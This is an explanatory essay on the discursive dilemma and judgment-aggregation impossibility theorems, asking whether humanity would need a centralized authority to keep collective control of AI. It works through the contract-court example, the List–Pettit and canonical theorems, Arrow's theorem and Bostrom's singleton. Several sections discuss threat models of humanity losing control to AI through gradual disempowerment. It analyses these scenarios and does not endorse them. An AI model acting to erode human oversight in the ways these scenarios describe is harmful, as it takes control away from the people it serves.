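# The discursive dilemma and whether humanity needs centralized decision-making to control AI as one agent

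## How consistent people can form an inconsistent group

The discursive dilemma arises when several people, each with consistent opinions, vote on connected questions and the majority answers contradict one another. Legal scholars, philosophers and economists have studied the problem since the early 1990s, mostly with courts and committees in mind. It bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the debate about AI concerns whether "humanity" will keep control of it, which treats humanity as a single agent that can hold a view and act on it.

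The standard example is a court case in which a plaintiff claims that a defendant breached a contract. Under the law, three judges must hold the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. They judge as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
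| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Each judge's views are consistent. Judge A thinks the contract was valid but the defendant did not breach it. Judge B thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade, but the contract was not valid. Judge C thinks the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. Yet a majority holds that the contract was valid, a majority that the defendant breached it, and a majority that the defendant is not liable. Under the law that all three judges accept, these findings cannot all be true.

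Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, traces the contradiction to how the majorities overlap. A and C form the majority on validity, B and C form the majority on breach, and only C belongs to both. The same problem can arise in larger groups. In a group of 101 people, two majorities of 51 must share at least one member but may share only one, so only one person may accept the conclusion that the two majority findings entail. If the conclusion rests on three reasons, each may have majority support even though nobody accepts all three.

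### From courts to other groups

The American legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, popularized the pattern as the "doctrinal paradox", so named because legal doctrine connects the questions. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces the paradox to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone, not to the pair's 1986 paper, which later writers often cite as its origin. He also points out that the contract case simplifies real contract law, and that the genuine cases Kornhauser and Sager examined were too intricate to look paradoxical. Condorcet observed a related problem in 1785, when he noted that the propositions a majority of voters accepts about candidates can form an "inconsistent system".

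Kornhauser and Sager were troubled that a court has two defensible ways of counting. It can count the judges' verdicts, in which case the defendant wins, or count their votes on each issue and then apply the law to the results, in which case the plaintiff wins. Mongin explains that counting verdicts respects the decision each judge would have reached alone, while counting issue by issue ensures that the ruling rests on the kind of reasons the law demands of any single judge. Kornhauser and Sager concluded that neither method is always better and that judges who run into the paradox should discuss it openly and vote on which method to use.

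Pettit argued that the problem in courts is a special case of a more general one, which he named the discursive dilemma. In his account, it can arise wherever people deliberate together and agree that certain considerations bear on a conclusion, including in appointment committees, trade unions, churches and governments. It can also arise over time. A group may vote on one question after another without ever agreeing on reasons, but sooner or later its earlier answers will logically determine the answer to a new question, and the members will have to choose between following a new majority vote and staying consistent with their past decisions. The judges in the example could restore consistency by changing their conclusion, but they could do so just as well by withdrawing the finding of breach.

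Mongin thinks the important difference is a formal one. When Pettit and the political theorist Christian List reconstructed the court case in 2002, they added the legal rule to the table as a fourth proposition, which all three judges accept. The group's judgments on the four propositions then contradict one another, regardless of which count as reasons and which as the conclusion. Mongin has doubts about whether this describes what courts do, since judges do not normally vote on the law in the same way as on the facts. But it made the problem accessible to logicians, who later proved that it extends well beyond majority voting.

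List's *Collective Wisdom* gives a plausible historical example from politics, taken from the social theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly had to decide between one legislative chamber and two. In simplified terms, the reactionaries wanted to destabilize the regime and thought two chambers would stabilize it. The moderates wanted stability and agreed that two chambers would provide it. The radicals also wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. Because the three groups were roughly equal in size, there was a majority for stability, a majority for the belief that two chambers would provide it, and a majority against two chambers. The Assembly voted only on the last question, so the votes did not reveal the contradiction. Elster thinks separate votes on the reasons might have reversed the result, but only if nobody had voted strategically, which he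 admits is a big assumption. The same pattern could arise in a group deciding whether a certain kind of AI is dangerous, whether a pause would reduce the danger, and whether to pause.

However, many groups can ignore the problem. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) describes three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Two of them want the bistro, one for its food and the other because it is around the corner, although she agrees with the third friend that the rib restaurant has better food. If the friends voted on reasons, majorities would agree that quality should decide and that the rib restaurant has the better food, so they would go there even though only one of them wants to. Plainly they should go to the bistro, because each has the last word on her own preferences and owes the others no justification. Judgments are different because they can be wrong by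 a standard outside the person who makes them.

Demanding shared reasons can even do harm. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List imagines legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty, some for its religious meaning and some for the tourists, but a majority rejects each proposed reason. Under what he calls the minimal liberal account, they should pass the law and keep their reasons to themselves. Under the comprehensive deliberative account, at the other extreme, a decision without publicly agreed reasons lacks legitimacy. Mongin regards Pettit's extension of the dilemma to a whole political society as speculative. Anyone who applies it to humanity must therefore show that at least some decisions about AI need shared reasons, as a court's ruling does and a choice of restaurant does not.

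### The basic terms

An *agenda* is the set of logically connected propositions that a group has to judge, each with its negation. In an example from List, a university committee deciding whether to give a lecturer a permanent post has to judge three propositions: she is an excellent teacher, she is an excellent researcher, and she should get the post. If the committee requires excellence in both teaching and research, its answers to the first two settle the third.

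*Coherence* means consistency among a group's judgments at one time and, where this report says so, with its earlier commitments. In Pettit's example, a political party votes in March against raising taxes, in June for more spending on defence, and in September for more spending on everything else. Each member may still have a consistent budget. One would fund defence by cutting other programmes, another would fund other programmes by cutting defence, and a third would raise taxes to fund both. But the party has voted to spend more on everything without raising taxes, which it cannot do unless it borrows.

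*Responsiveness* is the degree to which the group's judgment on each proposition follows its members' judgments on that proposition. In an example from Pettit, three workers own their company and consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense if, and only if, the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker denies a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so each claim has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers reject the sacrifice. A direct vote on the sacrifice would be fully responsive to their judgments about it. Under a *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on the three claims and accepts whatever conclusion they entail, which would commit the workers to a sacrifice that none of them supports. Strictly speaking, the *discursive dilemma* is the choice between following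 the majority on every proposition and holding consistent judgments overall.

A *group agent* is a group organized so that it holds beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them fairly reliably. Acting together once does not make a group an agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes strangers on a beach who save a drowning child by forming a human chain. Nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done had the child been stuck on a cliff. A social club, by contrast, has standing goals and procedures that its members can apply to new situations.

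A *humanity-level agent* would be a group agent whose members are all human beings, or whose decisions bind all of them. None exists at present. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that humanity has no defined locus of authority and no explicit objectives, but that it sometimes behaves like a single entity, as when people noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban. By Pettit's test, one such success proves little about agency, since the strangers on the beach also succeeded.

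### Why the question arises for AI

Much technical work on AI safety tries to make each system do what its designers or users intend. Even if this work succeeded completely and every AI system obeyed its user, people might not collectively control the result. Companies, ministries and armies would each direct their systems towards their own ends, and the combined outcome might be one that nobody had chosen or could change.

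In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) build their case on this gap and state that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over society through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. Each handover may make sense to the person who decides on it, but the danger comes from their combined effect.

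Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems needed human labour and thought to function. AI that does the same work more cheaply removes that need, and anyone who refuses to adopt it falls behind competitors. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. They add that pressure in one area spreads to the others, as when companies use their new wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

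Chin and colleagues raise a similar worry. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so humanity could lose control even if no AI gained it. The threshold for catastrophe should be high, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation does not qualify. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of the gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

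Gradual disempowerment would come about through competition and piecemeal delegation, with no vote on the whole, so it is not itself a discursive dilemma. But people who tried to prevent it could face one. They would have to decide which tasks to reserve for humans, how much income to give up for that, and how to treat those who don't comply, and then keep to those decisions for years. These questions are linked much as contract, breach and liability are, so majorities could answer them inconsistently.

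### Three meanings of "centralized"

A natural fear is that humanity could avoid such contradictions only by becoming centralized. That word covers three different things.

A *whole-agenda procedure* is any rule for deciding connected propositions together instead of one by one. Judges use one when they vote on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, then derive liability from those votes. Power is *concentrated* when the judgments of a few people determine the group's judgments. Pettit takes the extreme case from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group could act as one by appointing a single spokesperson whose word counts as the group's view. A *single binding authority* is one body whose decisions everyone must follow, regardless of how many people control it or how they vote.

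A group can have a single binding authority and a whole-agenda procedure without any one member dominating. The three-judge court is a single binding authority for the two parties before it, and when it counts votes issue by issue, it also follows a whole-agenda procedure, but no judge dominates the others. The ruling in the example matches Judge C's opinion on every point, but if Judge A had joined Judge B in thinking the contract invalid, the same procedure would have produced a ruling that C disagreed with. From the public's point of view, though, three people have decided, so whether anyone dominates depends on who counts as a member of the group.

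People disagree about whether adopting a whole-agenda procedure would lead humanity to concentrate power in a single binding authority. Some think it would, because staying consistent would often mean overriding most people, and a central authority would have to do that. A more hopeful view, close to Pettit's account of group agents in general, is that people can form consistent collective judgments democratically and stay in charge of the result. Others deny that humanity needs to become one agent. They can draw on Chin and colleagues' point that civilization is resilient because it has many peoples and institutions, which fail for unrelated reasons when they fail.

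## What the impossibility theorems prove

Much of the fear that coherence would force humanity to centralize comes from a set of mathematical theorems. The contract case shows only that majority voting can fail, which leaves open whether another rule, such as a two-thirds threshold, would avoid the problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proved that a very wide range of rules fail in the same way. Later work proved a stronger theorem, which leaves only rules that always copy one person's judgments.

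### The 2002 theorem

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda contains two separate propositions (P and Q), the compound proposition "P and Q", and the negations of all three. In the contract case, P is "the contract was valid", Q is "the defendant breached it", and "P and Q" is the condition for liability. Each member submits a set of judgments, and a rule converts these sets into group judgments. List and Pettit asked whether any rule could meet four conditions at once.

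*Universal domain* means that the rule works for every possible combination of opinions, however much the members disagree, provided each member is consistent and takes a position on every issue.

The group's judgments must also be *complete and consistent*. They are complete if, for each proposition, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation. They are consistent if they can all be true together. List and Pettit split consistency into two parts: the group must never accept both a proposition and its negation, and it must accept whatever follows from its other judgments. The second part matters because a group could accept P, Q and not-(P and Q) without accepting any proposition along with its negation. Once the group also accepts (P and Q), which follows from its first two judgments, it contradicts the third.

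*Anonymity* means that the group's judgments don't depend on who holds which opinions. If two members swapped their entire sets of judgments, the group's judgments would stay the same.

*Systematicity* combines independence and neutrality. Independence means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what members think about that proposition. Neutrality means that the group applies the same test to every proposition. If two votes out of three are enough to accept P, they must also be enough to accept Q and to accept not-(P and Q).

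List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all of these conditions. The proof for three people takes only a few lines. Suppose they judge as follows.

| | P | Q | P and Q | Not-(P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Votes in favour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it, and the rule is the same for every proposition. P, Q and not-(P and Q) each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none of them.

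If two votes suffice, the group accepts P, Q and not-(P and Q), which is a contradiction. If two votes do not suffice, the group accepts none of the three. But its judgments have to be complete, so it must accept their negations: not-P, not-Q and "P and Q". This is also a contradiction, because "P and Q" cannot be true when P is false.

The same argument works for any larger group with an odd number of members, because people can be added in pairs, one accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of P, Q and not-(P and Q), so the three propositions still have equal support. In a group of 101, each proposition would have 51 supporters.

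Groups with an even number of members face the simpler problem of ties. If half of them accept "P and Q" and the other half reject it, a rule that only counts supporters has to treat the proposition and its negation alike. The theorem would not be very interesting if it depended on ties, but List and Pettit point out that it also holds for groups with an odd number of members, where ties cannot occur.

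Since the proof does not rely on majority rule, it also applies to many other rules. If the three people above required unanimity, they would reach no judgment on anything, which violates completeness. If they required at least two-thirds, they would contradict themselves just as they do under majority rule.

### How a dictator appears

The theorem's weak point is systematicity. List and Pettit admit that it is more controversial than the other conditions. Mongin argues that it has no moral or political justification, because it forces a group to treat all propositions alike, regardless of what they mean. A court, for example, may have good reason to demand more support for a finding of guilt than for a finding of innocence.

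Later authors therefore dropped neutrality and kept independence, which is easier to defend. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018) explains that independence prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the group's answer to one question by adding or removing others. Independence also helps keep members honest. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) gives the example of a judge who believes there was a breach but denies it to prevent a finding of liability. This works under a premise-based procedure because votes on the breach affect the verdict on liability.

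Between 2002 and 2010, Nehring and Puppe, Dokow and Holzman, and Dietrich and List published versions of what Mongin calls the "canonical theorem". The theorem keeps universal domain, complete and consistent group judgments, and independence. It replaces neutrality and anonymity with unanimity, which requires only that the group accept any proposition that every member accepts. If the propositions on the agenda are richly enough connected, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships. A *dictator* here is a person whose judgments match the group's on every proposition, whatever the other members think.

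List gives a proof that shows where the dictator comes from. A set of members is a winning coalition for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever everyone in the set accepts it and everyone else rejects it. On a richly connected agenda, a coalition that wins on one proposition wins on all of them.

The people who belong to both of two winning coalitions must then form a winning coalition themselves. Suppose that exactly the members of one winning coalition accept P, and exactly the members of another accept Q. The group accepts both propositions, so it must also accept "P and Q". But only the people in both coalitions accept "P and Q", so their support alone must be enough for the group to accept it.

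Repeating this step produces smaller and smaller winning coalitions, until only the people who belong to every winning coalition remain. Suppose Anna is one of them. If she accepted a proposition that everyone else rejected, and the group rejected it too, everyone except Anna would be a winning coalition for its negation. That is impossible, because Anna belongs to every winning coalition. So the group has to agree with Anna even when everyone else disagrees with her, which makes her a dictator.

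The word "dictator" is misleading, though, because the definition covers only the match between one person's judgments and the group's. Force, length of office and accountability are not part of it. If a group adopted an elected official's judgments on everything, she would count as a dictator even if the members could dismiss her at any time. But the match must hold for every combination of opinions the members could have, so Judge C is not a dictator. The issue-by-issue ruling matched C's opinion only because of how the other two judges voted.

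The absence of a dictator is also a very low standard, which a group can meet even when power is highly concentrated. A rule under which five people settle every question for billions of others has no dictator in the formal sense, as long as none of the five always prevails.

### Which agendas cause trouble

Majority voting gives consistent results on simple agendas. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so they can never accept two propositions that contradict each other. The results can become inconsistent once the agenda contains three or more propositions that contradict one another jointly but are compatible if any one of them is left out, such as P, Q and not-(P and Q).

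*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) describes the same boundary in terms of the rules that connect the questions. Majority voting by an odd-numbered group is always safe if and only if these rules amount to a list of "either–or" statements with at most two parts each. For example, "if A, then B" is safe because it means "either not A, or B", but "if P and Q, then R" is not, because it means "either not P, or not Q, or R", which has three parts.

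The canonical theorem covers every kind of rule but requires a more tightly connected agenda. The main requirement is that the agenda be *path-connected*, meaning that a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on it to any other, including its own negation. Each inference may use other propositions on the agenda as extra assumptions, which may change from step to step, but those assumptions alone must not rule out the premise or prove the conclusion.

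The contract case meets this requirement if the judges also vote on the legal rule, which holds that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. If we assume that there was a breach and that the legal rule is false, then "the contract was valid" implies "the defendant is not liable", because both conditions for liability hold but the rule linking them to liability is false. If we instead assume that there was a breach and that the rule is true, then "the defendant is not liable" implies "the contract was not valid". Together, these two steps lead from "the contract was valid" to its negation.

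A similar chain leads from "the contract was not valid" back to "the contract was valid." If the contract was not valid and the rule is false, the defendant is liable. If he is liable and the rule is true, the contract was valid.

The other requirement is that the agenda be *even-number negatable*. This means it contains a set of propositions that are jointly inconsistent but become consistent if any one is removed. Negating some two of them must also make the set consistent. For instance, P, Q and not-(P and Q) are inconsistent, but not-P, not-Q and not-(P and Q) are consistent. According to List, the only agendas that fail this test are those whose logical connections can be expressed using only "not" and "if and only if".

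An agenda of P, Q and "P if and only if Q" shows why the exception matters. A group with an odd number of members could accept a proposition whenever an odd number of them accept it. This rule has no dictator, respects unanimity, treats each proposition separately and never produces a contradiction on that agenda. But it is absurd, because one additional supporter can turn acceptance into rejection. Nehring and Puppe's version of the theorem rules it out by adding *monotonicity*, the condition that an accepted proposition stays accepted if it gains supporters. Path-connectedness alone then leaves only dictatorships.

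Mongin doubts that the contract case satisfies the theorem's requirements, even if the judges vote on the law. In the chain above, a judge who rejects the legal rule is taken to claim that, in this case, the defendant is liable without both conditions being true, or not liable although they are. In ordinary speech, a judge who rejects the rule may mean only that it omits something, such as a deadline for bringing the claim. That judge could still hold that there was a valid contract, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff met the deadline, and the defendant is therefore liable. Mongin shows that the agenda is no longer path-connected when "if and only if" has this ordinary meaning.

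His objection leaves the theorem intact but makes it harder to apply. To know whether the theorem covers a group's decisions about AI, one would first have to write down the propositions the group votes on and decide exactly how they are connected, since knowing that the questions are related is not enough.

### Avoiding a dictator by giving everyone a veto

If the judges take the law as given and vote only on the remaining questions, their agenda is just P, Q, "P and Q", and their negations. This agenda is not path-connected. P implies not-Q if we assume not-(P and Q), but no chain leads from a negative proposition to a positive one, because every inference from a negative proposition leads to another negative one. For example, if P is false, then "P and Q" is false, and if "P and Q" is false while Q is true, then P is false.

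A rule without a dictator can exploit this asymmetry. The group accepts each of P, Q and "P and Q" if every member accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The rule is complete because the group always accepts either a proposition or its negation. It satisfies independence because the group decides each proposition separately. It is consistent because everyone accepts "P and Q" exactly when everyone accepts P and everyone accepts Q. In the three-person example, the group would accept not-P, not-Q and not-(P and Q), which are compatible.

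The rule even satisfies anonymity. It violates only one condition from the 2002 theorem, the neutrality half of systematicity, because a positive claim is accepted only if everyone votes for it, while a single vote against it is enough to accept its negation.

The drawback is that each member has a veto. In the example, the group denies both P and Q even though two of its three members accept each. Suppose humanity, acting as one agent, used this rule to decide whether a certain kind of AI is dangerous and whether a pause would reduce the danger, having agreed to pause if and only if both are true. Any person on Earth could then prevent the pause. The phrasing of the question would matter a great deal, because if people had instead agreed that development may continue if and only if it is safe and beneficial, any person could stop development.

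The group cannot fix this by reversing the rule and accepting every positive claim that at least one member accepts. If one member accepts only P, another accepts only Q, and nobody accepts "P and Q", the group would accept P and accept Q but not accept "P and Q".

Any group that judges each proposition separately will find vetoes hard to avoid. Mongin reports a theorem by Nehring and Puppe about agendas that contain at least one genuinely compound proposition, such as "P and Q", and the simple propositions that make it up. On these agendas, any rule that satisfies independence and monotonicity and can produce every consistent set of judgments gives at least one person a veto over at least one proposition. This holds even where the canonical theorem does not apply.

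A group could also give up completeness and leave some questions open. But List explains that if the group must still accept everything that follows from its judgments, and the agenda is rich enough for the canonical theorem to apply, the only remaining rules are oligarchies. Under an oligarchy, the group accepts whatever all members of some fixed subgroup accept and leaves the rest undecided. If the subgroup includes everyone, the rule amounts to unanimity.

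Supermajority rules become possible if the group also need not accept what follows from its judgments. For P, Q and "P and Q", a threshold above two-thirds prevents contradictions, because any three majorities of that size share at least one member, whose own judgments are consistent. But suppose that seven people out of ten accept P, seven accept Q, and only four accept both. The group accepts P and Q separately but reaches no judgment on "P and Q", because neither it nor its negation has seven supporters. If "P and Q" is the condition for acting, the group's judgments do not settle whether to act.

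The safe threshold also rises with the complexity of the agenda. If ten propositions contradict one another only when all ten are taken together, only a threshold above nine-tenths of the members guarantees consistency. List thinks supermajority rules may suit bodies with a strong tradition of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, but he warns of stalemate.

### The comparison with Arrow's theorem

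The best-known impossibility theorem about voting, proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, concerns preferences rather than judgments. Condorcet had already noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle. If one person ranks x above y above z, another ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions: it works for every combination of individual rankings, it respects unanimous preferences, its ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two, and it has no dictator, meaning a member whose preferences always prevail.

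List and Pettit compared their theorem with Arrow's in a 2004 companion paper, also titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, and found that neither theorem simply follows from the other. Unlike Arrow's, their theorem does not require the group to respect unanimity. But it requires anonymity, which is much stronger than ruling out a dictator, and systematicity, which is stronger than a ban on considering other propositions when judging one.

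The canonical theorem is closer to Arrow's. Dietrich and List treated a ranking as a set of judgments on propositions such as "x is preferable to y". Condorcet's circle then becomes an ordinary case of inconsistent majority judgments, and Arrow's conditions become universal domain, respect for unanimity, independence and the absence of a dictator. With three or more options, the agenda is path-connected and even-number negatable, so Arrow's theorem follows for people who are never indifferent between two options. Mongin notes that allowing indifference requires a more roundabout proof. Arrow's dictator is also slightly weaker, since the group need not follow him when he is indifferent.

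The veto rule that works for P, Q and "P and Q" does not work for rankings. Suppose that a group ranks z above y above x by default, and reverses the order of a pair only if every member does. One member ranks x above z above y, and another ranks y above x above z. Both put x above z, so the group does too. They disagree about the other two pairs, so the group keeps z above y and y above x. The group's ranking is then circular, with x above z, z above y, and y above x. Neither "x is preferable to y" nor its negation, "y is preferable to x", is a safe default, because each can support further conclusions about the ranking.

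### What the theorems leave open

A group that wants to avoid a dictator must give up at least one of the other conditions, but the theorems do not determine which. If opinions vary only within certain limits, the group can give up universal domain and keep majority voting. It can also change the agenda, as judges do when they stop voting on the law.

Even the rule that a group should accept its members' unanimous judgments is open to question. In a case adapted from Mongin's formal example, three doctors are each sure that a patient has a different one of three illnesses. All three agree that the patient has at least one of the illnesses, but if they vote on each illness separately, they reject every one by two votes to one. Mongin questions how much weight a unanimous judgment deserves when people hold it for incompatible reasons. The doctors could avoid the contradiction by setting their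 unanimous judgment aside, but they would then have to conclude that the patient has none of the illnesses, which all three believe is false.

A group that gives up independence judges the propositions on its agenda together rather than one at a time. It can use a premise-based procedure, or it can choose the consistent set of judgments that differs least from its members' judgments. The second method does not require the group to separate premises from conclusions or give any member a special role.

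Relaxing independence only partly does not always avoid the impossibility. Dietrich and Mongin proved a version of the canonical theorem in which independence applies only to the premises, but the group must respect unanimity on both premises and conclusions. If the premises are richly enough connected, these conditions allow only procedures in which one person dictates the group's judgments on the premises. When "if and only if" is read in its strict logical sense, this result applies to the contract case if the judges vote on the legal rule as one of the premises, but not if they take the rule as given.

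All of these theorems also assume that judgments are yes or no. List points out that a group can average its members' probabilities without facing the same impossibility. Suppose the three people in the proof are certain of their opinions. On average, they give P a probability of two-thirds, Q two-thirds, and "P and Q" one-third. These figures are coherent, and each depends only on what the members think about that one proposition. But if the group has to act, and accepts whatever is more likely than not, it accepts P and Q separately but rejects "P and Q". Averaging probabilities therefore helps a group that only needs to express how confident it is, but doesn't solve the problem for a group that needs firm answers to connected questions.

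The theorems don't prove that a coherent group must have a hierarchy. Letting one person decide everything would satisfy the canonical theorem's conditions, but if the group relaxed one condition, many other arrangements would satisfy the rest. Someone who thinks humanity could stay coherent only by concentrating power therefore also needs to show why those arrangements would fail among billions of people or would end up putting a few of them in charge.

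## The view that a coherent humanity must override its members and act from a centre

The theorems alone do not imply that a coherent humanity would centralize, but Pettit's account of how groups develop over time gives that view more support. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit argues that a group with a lasting purpose will eventually have to reject a view that most of its members hold to keep acting as one agent. He calls this *collectivizing reason*. The group checks its judgments against one another and corrects them where they clash, instead of relying on each member to be consistent.

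### How a group's past comes to bind it

Pettit begins with people who pursue a common purpose. They need shared judgments about what they could do and which means would work. A tug-of-war team can manage without discussing these questions, but most groups have to talk, and over time they put a series of judgments on record. The discursive dilemma arises when most members want an answer that contradicts the record.

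Pettit thinks the group could live with the contradiction now and then, but not as a habit. Actions that follow from contradictory judgments cannot all advance the same purpose, and a group that keeps contradicting itself will lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders. The group also cannot always restore consistency by dropping an earlier commitment, because then its decisions would never bind it and nobody could rely on them. So it must often let earlier judgments determine new ones, which in practice usually means using something like a premise-based procedure.

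Suppose AI systems run most of the world's power grids, and a world assembly of three equally large blocs votes on one question a year. Everyone agrees that the assembly should pay for a reserve of human operators if and only if the answer to both earlier questions is yes.

| | Year 1: Must people always be able to run the grids without AI? | Year 2: Is a reserve of human operators the only way to ensure that? | Year 3: Should the assembly pay for the reserve? |
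|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Bloc B wants a safeguard but thinks simple backup equipment would provide one. Bloc C thinks the safeguard is unnecessary, though it agrees that only human operators could provide it. No two of the majority decisions contradict each other, so nobody notices a problem until the third year. If the assembly then follows the new majority, it remains committed to a safeguard that it refuses to fund. If it funds the safeguard, it overrides two of the three blocs. It could also withdraw one of its earlier decisions, but each of those had a majority too, and an assembly that gave up its safeguards whenever it had to pay for them would soon have little control.

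Whoever sets the order of the votes can also determine which majority loses. If the assembly had voted on the money first, it would have refused to pay. It would then have voted for the safeguard and, to stay consistent, would have had to conclude that something other than human operators could provide it, which two of the three blocs deny.

Voting on amounts instead of yes-or-no questions would not reliably prevent contradictions. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that a group can also contradict itself if it takes the average or median of its members' judgments on each of several connected quantities.

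Pettit accepts that collectivizing reason may set a group against all of its members at once. In his example of the worker-owned company, the chairperson could announce that the group firmly intends to give up the pay rise when no worker intends to. He thinks a group must accept such gaps to be an agent at all. But he also describes group agents as persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They are bounded in that they form judgments only on matters that concern their purpose. A humanity-level agent that existed to control AI would need consistent judgments about operators, limits and penalties, but not about religion or most of economic life.

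### From political parties to humanity

Pettit doesn't think that every large collection of people has to be consistent. The party in his budget example would be ridiculed for its contradictory views on tax and spending, but if a poll found much the same views among the public, nobody could fairly blame the public, because it never undertook to keep its opinions consistent. Humanity today is much more like the public than the party, so anyone who applies Pettit's reasoning to it must first explain why it should become more like the party. The control of AI offers a possible reason, and the argument would run as follows.

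1. To keep control of AI over the long term, humanity needs goals that are stable and consistent with one another.
2. Because decisions about AI are closely connected, only a whole-agenda procedure can keep them consistent.
3. Billions of people can run a whole-agenda procedure only through a body that fixes the questions, keeps a record of past answers and enforces the result.
4. That body would be a central authority, and it would often have to act against what most people think.
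5. Humanity can therefore keep control of AI only under a central and often unresponsive authority.

Neither Pettit nor List draws this conclusion. Pettit's examples are courts, parties, companies and churches. Pettit (2023) also counts states as group agents but does not infer that the world needs one. No published author appears to make the whole argument, so it is best to treat it as a reconstruction from parts that different writers supply.

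Writers who do favour a global authority generally give reasons that don't depend on majorities contradicting one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* mentions war, weapons of mass destruction, poverty, financial instability, pandemics and climate change among their reasons. Crawford (2025), in *Does the World Need a Government?*, appeals to humanity's survival and well-being on a fragile planet. Dufek, in *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defence*, comes nearest to the reconstructed conclusion, because he thinks the world needs a coercive authority and doubts that it could be recognizably democratic, but he is writing about defending the Earth against asteroids.

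The premise about stable goals is plausible but easy to overstate. Chin and colleagues list the inability "to set or re-set goals" as one way control can fail. Humanity would lack control if it could never change a goal, just as it would if it could not keep one. Control requires commitments that bind until people openly revise them, and Pettit's account allows for that.

The premise about procedures relies on the impossibility theorems. It holds only if the questions on the agenda have enough logical connections between them, and only if people are unwilling to give individuals vetoes or to leave important questions open. Even then, it does not determine who runs the procedure.

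### Bostrom's singleton

The best-known concept of a world with one decision-maker is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

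The definition does not specify who governs. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, but Bostrom also lists a democratic world republic. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, with its inhabitants or their elected representatives deciding what it does.

A singleton need not have a government. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, Bostrom would count them and their values together as an agency in his broad sense. Another of his examples is a moral code that tells people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people had adopted the code and could detect violations, the rest would have an interest in joining, and everyone would enforce it on everyone else. The code would count as a singleton only if it were detailed enough to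 coordinate action towards goals across the whole world.

Bostrom's reasons for wanting a good singleton all concern risk. A singleton could prevent arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, and a future in which competition pushes human evolution in a terrible direction. It could also stop one state or small group from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. These are failures of coordination between separate agents, and they can occur even when each agent is perfectly consistent, as when two states with clear and stable goals ruin each other in an arms race.

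The discursive dilemma is therefore not among Bostrom's reasons for a singleton, but it would be a problem for a democratic one. According to the entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, humanity would be a singleton if it behaved "roughly like a coherent agent". A world republic that decided each question by a separate majority vote could fail that test, because the majorities could contradict each other. Anyone who wants a democratic singleton for Bostrom's reasons would still have to decide how it should handle such contradictions.

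They would also have to accept the serious danger that a singleton could go wrong. Bostrom observes that when a single state goes wrong, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. With a singleton, there would be no outside states to do this, and with good enough surveillance and other security technology, it might last forever.

A humanity-level agent for controlling AI could work with less power than a singleton has. It would need final authority over certain uses of AI, since a state that could leave at will and build whatever it liked would defeat the purpose, but it would not obviously need authority over taxes or borders. It would therefore be less dangerous than a singleton, provided its powers stayed within those limits.

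### Does a common procedure need a single authority?

The weakest step in the reconstructed argument is the one from a whole-agenda procedure to a central body. The case for this step rests on more than the number of people involved. In the power grid example, suppose a region installs backup controls that use a little machine learning, then claims that people can now run its grid "without AI". Somebody has to decide whether that is true. If one court accepts the claim and another rejects it, their conflicting interpretations will bring back the contradictions that the procedure was supposed to remove. A consistent record therefore seems to need a final interpreter, whose rulings will have no effect unless someone can enforce them.

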